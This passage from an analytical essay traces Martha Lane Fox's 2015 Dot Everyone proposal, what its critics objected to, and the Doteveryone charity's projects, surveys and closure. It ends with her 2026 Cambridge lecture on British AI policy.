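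He wanted to combine all three, with government sponsoring an independent agency whose main method would be to encourage and protect innovation from below. This is a better case for an institution than Lane Fox made herself, because he accepted Glick's belief that good things on the internet start small and explained why they might need help to survive. It would also have changed the institution's job, since the agency would spend most of its effort on other people's projects, while Lane Fox's main concern was teaching.

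### A British institution for everyone

Neylon found the speech exciting and inspiring, but its national focus bothered him. He had helped write a set of principles for research infrastructure, the first of which is that such institutions must reach across borders. The proposal was meant for "everyone", but its purpose was to make Britain brilliant. He also found something "almost neo-colonial" in the hope that British frameworks for the online world would become "as widely adopted as the Westminster model of parliamentary democracy". Britain had exported its values before, often with good intentions, and he thought the results were equivocal at best.

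The line about Westminster is missing from the BBC's transcript, in which Lane Fox hopes only that the frameworks will be as respected and global as the rule of law. Other passages also differ. The Independent quotes her as saying that "everyone agrees" the law on personal data is inadequate, while the transcript has "most people". The most likely explanation is that she released a text in advance and changed it before or during delivery, since the transcript also contains some jokes that sound improvised.

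The objection still applies even though the line is missing. In an interview before the lecture, reported by ITPro, she credited Britain with spreading the rule of law around the world and suggested that it do something similar for this century. In the transcript, she wants to "embed our national values in the digital world" and recalls that Britain was once the powerhouse of the world.

Lane Fox could have defended the national focus on practical grounds, but did not. Taxes, schools and government contracts are national, and no global public exists to give an institution its mandate. Neylon partly accepted this when he admitted that his own principles served researchers and were just as exclusive. He proposed several competing institutions, each expressing its own values and seeking common ground with the others. That suits the ethical questions, on which no single country has special authority,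 but it would add little to teaching basic skills, because the pupils all live in Britain.

Clark also disliked the national focus, but his objection was that the internet has no borders, so the real contest was over international regulation. He complained that Lane Fox never mentioned net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all traffic alike. She did leave it out, which is odd for a lecture on the internet's public values, because American regulators had adopted strong net neutrality rules only a month earlier. Britain's rules came from the European Union that November, which supports Clark on both points. But he was too pessimistic about national regulators, as the CMA's work on Apple and Google shows. He also overstated how much regulation was in the speech, since neither of her hard levers was a rule for the internet.

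### A vague proposal and its readers

Clark reasonably asked what on earth Lane Fox meant by the sentence proposing "frameworks" in honour of Magna Carta's anniversary. Her defence was that she couldn't be more prescriptive "because I think it's essential we work it out together". This fits an institution whose agenda the public would set, but it let people support or oppose institutions they had imagined themselves.

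*It's not OK not to understand the internet anymore* reports that Mark Pearson, founder of the voucher website MyVoucherCodes, feared positive discrimination and quotas. Lane Fox had not proposed quotas, although free training for unemployed women does give women some preference. Clark asked what problem more women in technology would solve. Lane Fox had named two, unfairness and badly designed products. Jess Stephens, the marketing chief of a messaging company, said she would "go out on a limb" and say that every woman in the industry had a story like the one about the investor.

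Two commentators read the lecture differently on disability. Bloor Research's writer, an accessibility campaigner, expected Dot Everyone to include disabled people because of its name, and partly because Lane Fox's own serious injuries had taught her why access matters. Watling heard the lecture discuss people who lacked skills but not people who lacked access, and thought this turned a political problem into a personal failing. She was slightly unfair, since Lane Fox did complain that superfast broadband had not reached everyone. But that complaint was about speed, and the lecture offered nothing on the price of a connection or the software a blind person needs to use it.

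Some of the criticism was about Lane Fox herself. Clark called her "as 'establishment' as you get" and said she had achieved little as digital champion despite considerable funding. The Guardian's profile of her, published the day before the lecture, had already called such criticism unfair because her resources were limited, and quoted Mike Bracken as saying that GDS "simply wouldn't have happened without Martha". This defends her record on government websites well, but only partly answers the criticism of her work on digital inclusion, which was the job Clark meant. Official statistics show that the number of adults who had never used the internet fell from about 10 million in 2009 to 7.4 million at the end of 2012. Nobody can say how much of that fall she caused, because the number would have fallen anyway as phones improved and younger people grew up.

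Richard Sambrook, a journalism professor at Cardiff University and former head of BBC News, called the lecture a "tour de force". In support of Dot Everyone, he cited Cardiff's new master's degree in computational journalism, which combined programming with reporting and had three women for every man. The course suggests that women will take up technical training when somebody designs it to appeal to them, but Cardiff did this within an existing public institution and didn't need a new one.

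## How the proposal became Doteveryone

By the end of July 2015 Lane Fox had stopped waiting for the prime minister. In *Great news! It's all systems go*, Lane Fox (2015) told the people who had signed her petition that the organisation was in "full start up mode" and would launch in November. She had raised money with a short document, which she put online for comment, but did not tell the signatories who the donors were. The organisation would have "no grand office, no big teams", only a few people running short projects with clear aims.

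### A charity without hard levers

In April 2016 the new organisation merged with Go ON UK, Lane Fox's digital skills charity. According to Age UK London's *Past Projects* (2015), Go ON UK had ten partners, including the BBC, Lloyds, the Post Office and TalkTalk. Its work included one-to-one sessions in Croydon, which volunteers held twice a week for 30 weeks. Doteveryone probably also took over Go ON UK's legal identity, since the company and charity numbers in its reports belong to sequences from about 2009 and 2012, years before the lecture.

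Russell Davies, Doteveryone's interim chief executive, spent part of 2016 narrowing its aims to a few core projects. That October, Lane Fox (2016) announced in *A new CEO for Doteveryone* that Rachel Coldicutt, who ran products and services, would succeed him on 1 November. The charity stayed small, and its closing report lists 39 staff over five years.

As a charity, Doteveryone had no formal powers. The proposed compulsory course for parliamentarians became voluntary mentoring. The closest Doteveryone came to the contract rule was a 2020 discussion paper on how public bodies should buy digital services. But because its existence didn't depend on ministers, it was free to criticise them.

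Doteveryone still needed money from funders with interests in the subject. Its closing report, *Five years fighting for better tech for everyone*, lists 29 funders but not how much each gave. They include foundations such as the Wellcome Trust and Omidyar Network, companies such as BT and Accenture, and public bodies such as the Scottish Government and the UK Parliament. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, is also listed, although Lane Fox complained about Google in the lecture.

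*People, Power and Technology* (Miller, Kitcher and colleagues, 2020), Doteveryone's last big survey report, stated that funders did not influence its priorities or policy positions. Its recommendations give this claim some support. The government's digital department helped to pay for the report, which concluded that the government was not doing enough. The report also called for the CMA to enforce design standards on the largest platforms, which Google probably did not welcome. But funders can also influence a charity less visibly, by declining to support certain projects, and a list of donors would not show whether that happened.

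### Teaching four MPs

The mentoring scheme ran between May and July 2016. Doteveryone placed mentors for two months with four MPs from different parties (Yvette Cooper, Calum Kerr, Matt Warman and Norman Lamb) and their staff. It had first planned a three-month pilot in two Scottish MPs' offices, as Holyrood reported in *Scottish MPs to receive mentoring in bid to improve digital skills*.

The mentors found MPs' offices struggling with email. Each MP handled two to three thousand cases a year, on top of mass mailings from campaign sites, according to *Doteveryone calls for politicians to have digital mentors* (Hill, 2016). The mentors recommended software to keep each case's documents together and tools for answering campaign emails in bulk. Stella Creasy, a Labour MP who was not in the scheme, objected to a similar idea because constituents who did not get a personal reply would feel "fobbed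 off". Coldicutt replied that the tools would make it easier and faster for MPs to respond.

This help was useful, but mostly for running an office. Lane Fox had complained in 2015 that legislators did not understand encryption or data collection well enough to make laws about them, and better casework software does little to fix that. The scheme also helped only four MPs, well under 1% of the House of Commons. One of them, Warman, had run the Daily Telegraph's technology coverage before his election, so he was not the kind of politician she had in mind. Volunteers for such a scheme tend to be people who are already interested, so a compulsory course would have reached more of the MPs who needed it.

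### From skills to understanding

Digital skills had been Go ON UK's whole purpose, but Doteveryone gradually moved away from them. Its timeline lists one basic skills project, in two London boroughs, during its early years. It concentrated instead on what it called digital understanding. Doteveryone's *Executive Summary* (2018) defines skills as "knowing how to use the internet" and understanding as "knowing the implications of using the internet". For example, being able to buy a train ticket online is a skill, while knowing that the seller may record the search, share it and use it to choose advertisements is understanding.

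Doteveryone divided understanding into what people need as individuals, consumers, workers and members of society, and nobody had to learn all of it. A school leaver should know that employers may look at social media profiles, and a person on a tight budget should know that browsing history can affect prices. In each role, people could move from basic awareness to deeper questioning.

Lane Fox took this idea to the House of Lords on 7 September 2017. She told peers that nearly all British internet users could use a search engine, but only half could tell the results from the advertisements (Hansard (2017)). She asked the government for "a formal network of public organisations" to build the country's understanding and perhaps to support elected officials. She had moved some way towards critics such as Bryan Glick and Matt Edgar, who preferred networks to the single entity she had insisted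 on in 2015.

Some peers were not ready to move on from skills. Lord Knight, a former chair of Good Things Foundation, reminded the House that more than 10 million people still lacked the skills and confidence to benefit from digital technology. Lord Storey, a Liberal Democrat, pointed out that understanding is "for nought" to somebody who cannot afford a computer and whose library has closed. Lane Fox had said that the country needed both skills and understanding, but Doteveryone, a charity with a few dozen staff, could not do everything and in practice chose to focus on understanding.

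The minister, Lord Ashton, promised a digital charter and a body on the use and ethics of data, but he did not promise the network. The second promise led to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body set up in 2018. The CDEI later became one of Doteveryone's funders.

### What the public thought

Doteveryone's two national surveys were its most substantial research. For the first, funded by the BBC, the polling firm BritainThinks questioned 2,038 people online in December 2017 and another 500 by telephone who used the internet once a week or less. The telephone sample was a good decision because an online poll alone would have left out the people with least reason to like the internet.

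Doteveryone's *People, Power and Technology* (2018) found that half of respondents thought the internet had made life a lot better for "people like me", but only 12% thought its effect on society was very positive. The figures rise to 82% and 56% when milder positive answers are included. Respondents also objected to some trade-offs. For example, 69% found it unacceptable for an online retailer to give poor families free next-day delivery if local shops closed as a result.

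The second survey, of just over 2,000 people, was online only and finished on 1 March 2020, three weeks before lockdown. Eight focus groups met by video at the end of March. Some of the main results can be compared with those from the first survey.

| Answer | December 2017 | February to March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The internet has made life better for people like me | 82% | 81% |
| It has made life a lot better | 50% | 38% |
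| Its effect on society has been positive | 56% | 58% |
| I have no choice but to sign up, despite concerns | 47% | 47% |
| There is no point reading terms, as companies do what they want | 43% | 45% |

The drop in strong enthusiasm is probably real, because leaving out people who are seldom online should have raised the 2020 figure, but it fell by 12 points.

In 2020, 58% of respondents said the technology sector was regulated too little, 23% said about right and 2% said too much. The 58% should be treated with some caution, because people who don't know the rules are poorly placed to judge whether there are enough of them, and one focus group member said, "If there is regulation we don't know about it". But ignorance of the rules does not explain why almost thirty times as many people wanted more regulation as wanted less. Miller and colleagues also asked people to choose between heavier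 and lighter regulation after spelling out the drawbacks of each, and around six in ten still chose heavier.

Together, the two surveys cast doubt on the idea that understanding gives people power. The proportion of people who knew that companies collect what others share about them rose from 17% in 2017 to 57% in 2020, though a change in the questions probably explains part of such a large rise. Awareness of other kinds of data collection rose too, yet as the table shows, people felt no less resigned. Doteveryone accepted this and argued that people also need the opportunity and motivation to act on what they know. Someone who understands exactly how a social network uses personal data still has to accept its terms or leave a network that all their friends use. This is a good argument for regulation, but a weaker one for the teaching that Lane Fox had put first in 2015.

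### Women in technology

Doteveryone did very little towards the lecture's second aim. Its Fairer Tech Events programme gave grants of up to £500 to help people who are often excluded from technology events to attend them, speak at them or run them. It made 12 grants, worth at most £6,000 in total, and they were not only for women. In 2018 Doteveryone published *Women Invent the Future*, an anthology of feminist science fiction, on the theory that new stories can change the industry's culture.

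In the lecture, Lane Fox had called for free training for every unemployed woman in Britain, about 800,000 people at the time. £6,000 would have come to less than a penny for each of them. No small charity could have paid for such training, but Doteveryone could have campaigned for the government to do so. Its list of projects includes no such campaign.

Lane Fox remained concerned about the lack of women in leading technology roles, which she told the New Statesman was among the sector's most pressing issues. She also said that 85% of Doteveryone's staff were women, including its chief executive and chief technology officer. Doteveryone's hiring showed that a technology organisation can recruit women if it wants to, but its workforce was too small to make a difference to the national figures.

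### The trust mark and consequence scanning

Doteveryone's work on ethics began with an idea borrowed from Fairtrade, which, Lane Fox told the New Statesman, "started off with hippies and bananas" and persuaded large numbers of shoppers to care where products came from. In 2017 Doteveryone worked with start-ups and socially minded companies on a similar mark for trustworthy technology. It gave up because digital products "aren't bananas". They are more complicated and change with every software update, so a certificate could be out of date within weeks. This is a fair objection to certifying products, but it applies less to certifying companies for how they handle data or complaints, because those practices change more slowly.

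Doteveryone shifted its focus to the people who build the products. In its 2019 survey of British technology workers, 28% had seen decisions at work that they felt could have negative consequences for people or society. Of those, 18% had left a company as a result, or about 5% of all respondents. These figures reflect the workers' own judgements, and some of the decisions may have been harmless. More relevant to the charity's work, 78% of respondents wanted practical resources to help them think about the effects of their work.

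Its main answer was consequence scanning, a meeting in which a team thinks through the effects of a product before building it and again during development. The team first lists every consequence it can think of, intended or not. It then picks out the good ones to encourage and the bad ones to reduce, and sorts the consequences by whether it can act on them itself, only influence them through others, or only monitor them. Finally, it records them and returns to the list at later meetings.

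Suppose a GP surgery plans to let patients book appointments through an app. The intended consequence is a shorter telephone queue. Somebody points out that app users may take all the early slots before older patients get through by phone. Somebody else says a reminder on a shared phone could reveal an appointment to an abusive partner. The surgery can act on both risks by reserving slots for callers and leaving details out of reminders. If the app's identity check rejects people without a passport, the surgery can only press the supplier to change it. The surgery can also monitor whether patients over 75 are getting fewer appointments than before.

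The method is cheap and catches mistakes that people make through not thinking. Salesforce, the American software company, adopted it. A team will still miss anything that nobody in the room can imagine, and the method can do little about harm that a company already knows about and profits from, because the meeting has no power to stop a launch.

### The Office for Responsible Technology

In 2018 Doteveryone asked the state for a new body after all. *Regulating for Responsible Technology*, by Catherine Miller, Jacob Ohrvik-Stott and Rachel Coldicutt, proposed an independent Office for Responsible Technology. The office would strengthen existing regulators by finding gaps between them and providing expertise and foresight, give the public and policymakers evidence about the benefits and drawbacks of technologies, and help people get redress when technology harmed them.

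Regulation did have gaps, since no regulator had general responsibility for the harm done by what people posted on social networks. The Information Commissioner dealt with the networks' use of personal data, and the CMA with their market power. The Office was also better designed than Dot Everyone, because it would advise bodies that already had legal powers and so would need fewer of its own.

The House of Lords Communications Committee came close to endorsing the proposal. In March 2019, its report *Regulating in a Digital World* called for a "Digital Authority" to coordinate regulators, look out for new risks, advise on missing powers and keep Parliament informed. It could also have instructed regulators to deal with particular problems, a hard lever in Lane Fox's terms. The Authority's remit covered the first of Doteveryone's functions and much of the second, but helping individuals get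 redress was not among its main tasks.

A month later, the government proposed a narrower measure in its Online Harms White Paper. Companies whose services let users share content or talk to each other would have a legal duty of care, and a regulator would enforce it. Ofcom was given that role under the Online Safety Act 2023. The measure closed one large gap but didn't create a body to look for others. Doteveryone responded to the consultation and said it had helped shape the policy, but the duty of care owed more to Lorna Woods and William Perrin, who had developed the idea for the Carnegie UK Trust.

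Redress remained the weakest part. In 2020 only a third of the public knew where to go for help with a problem online, and 26% had reported one and seen nothing happen. Doteveryone and the complaints company Resolver built a prototype service to show how complaints might be handled. Doteveryone also wanted expert organisations to be able to bring complaints on the public's behalf. The Online Safety Act provides for such "super-complaints" about widespread problems, but Ofcom does not settle individual disputes, so people still have no ombudsman when a platform ignores their report.

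Miller and her co-authors renewed the call for the Office in May 2020, describing a systemic approach as "more necessary now than ever". On 12 May, the technology lawyers' association SCL published a summary headlined *Doteveryone report recommends creation of an Office for Responsible Technology* (2020).

### Closure

Doteveryone closed sixteen days later. In its announcement, also titled *Five years fighting for better tech for everyone*, the charity explained that it had started the debate, that the subject had become mainstream and that others could now take the work further. "We believe stopping can be important too," Lane Fox added.

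She gave a plainer reason elsewhere. *Weeknotes*, a blog post by someone who had worked with Doteveryone for four and a half years, quotes her as saying that "a small, independent charity hustling for funding" could never have continued the work as larger organisations could. The post also concedes that "the job may not be completely done". Both reasons are probably true. More organisations were working on the subject than in 2015, but a charity with secure funding would have been less likely to close within weeks of calling its main proposal more necessary than ever.

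Doteveryone did not come to treat its own survival as the goal, which Donald Clark had predicted such institutions would do. The lecture promised 50 projects in ten years, and the charity kept to that pace. Its timeline lists about 25 in five years, although many were reports and few were working services.

How much Doteveryone achieved is hard to judge, because most of the praise comes from people close to the charity. Its closing report quotes five admirers besides its own staff and the two organisations that took over its work, and three of the five worked for funders. Doteveryone's reports show that it understood the problems well and often early, but they cannot establish whether it changed how companies or ministers behaved.

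The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body founded in 2018 to make data and AI work for people and society, took over Doteveryone's research and website. The Open Data Institute, which Tim Berners-Lee and the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt had founded in 2012, took consequence scanning and the related tools. The Open Data Institute (2020) planned to combine them with its own toolkits and sell training in their use.

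### Who does the work now

Both heirs are still operating, but no single organisation in Britain does everything that Doteveryone did, let alone everything the lecture proposed. The Open Data Institute offers training and consultancy on data. The Ada Lovelace Institute has run national surveys of attitudes to AI with the Alan Turing Institute. In the survey published in 2025, 72% of people said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with the technology. The government has asked similar questions since December 2021, when the CDEI began a regular survey described in *Public attitudes to digital regulation*. In 2024 ministers renamed the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a name that includes Doteveryone's favourite phrase, "responsible technology".

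DSIT and Good Things Foundation handle basic skills, and Ofcom handles online harms. Coordination, the job Doteveryone most wanted the Office to do, falls mainly to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The CMA, the Information Commissioner and Ofcom formed this voluntary group in July 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined later. The forum has no power over its members. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Britain's Lost Advantage* calls for something stronger, with permanent bodies to coordinate AI policy among government, business and universities, and treats continuity as more important than money.

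Lane Fox went back to advising government. In *Ambitious and future-thinking* (Lane Fox, 2024), she described co-chairing the advisory board for a new "digital centre of government", where one question was what the next ten years should look like.

### The Cambridge lecture

On 26 November 2026, Lane Fox gave another public lecture, "We're all going to die! (Or are we?)", about AI, at Wolfson College, Cambridge. According to the abstract in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Annual Public Policy Lecture* (2026), she would argue for Britain to "forge its own path".

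Some of it would have been familiar to anyone who had watched the 2015 lecture. She complained that when ministers ask technology companies to show them the future, the companies show them their products. In the edited text, *Time to write our own rules*, Lane Fox (2026) argued that Britain had "nothing like the institutional or legislative capability" it needed. She wanted much more independent auditing of AI systems, and more people in government who know the technology well enough to disagree with its makers. That follows the example of GDS more closely than the compulsory course did. Britain has made a start with its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, but ministers cannot learn from those tests what to do about jobs or market power.

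She was also more modest than in 2015 about what the country could do. She accepted that Britain was "unlikely to determine the trajectory of frontier AI" and distinguished controlling a technology from influencing it. She objected to technology companies telling people that AI gives them "agency", since a graduate has very little influence over an employer's decision to stop hiring graduates.

Lane Fox wanted Britain to gain influence through industry, by becoming useful enough to other countries that they would depend on it in return, as chipmakers abroad depend on Japan for specialist materials. She did not want self-sufficiency. Verity Harding and colleagues at Cambridge had divided the AI supply chain into 137 elements and found that Britain had a position in 41 of them, only a few of which appeared in the policy documents they examined.

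This is more realistic than exporting British values, but 41 out of 137 only counts the places where Britain is present. Japan has influence because its customers would struggle to find another supplier. A country could hold 41 positions without being hard to replace in any of them.
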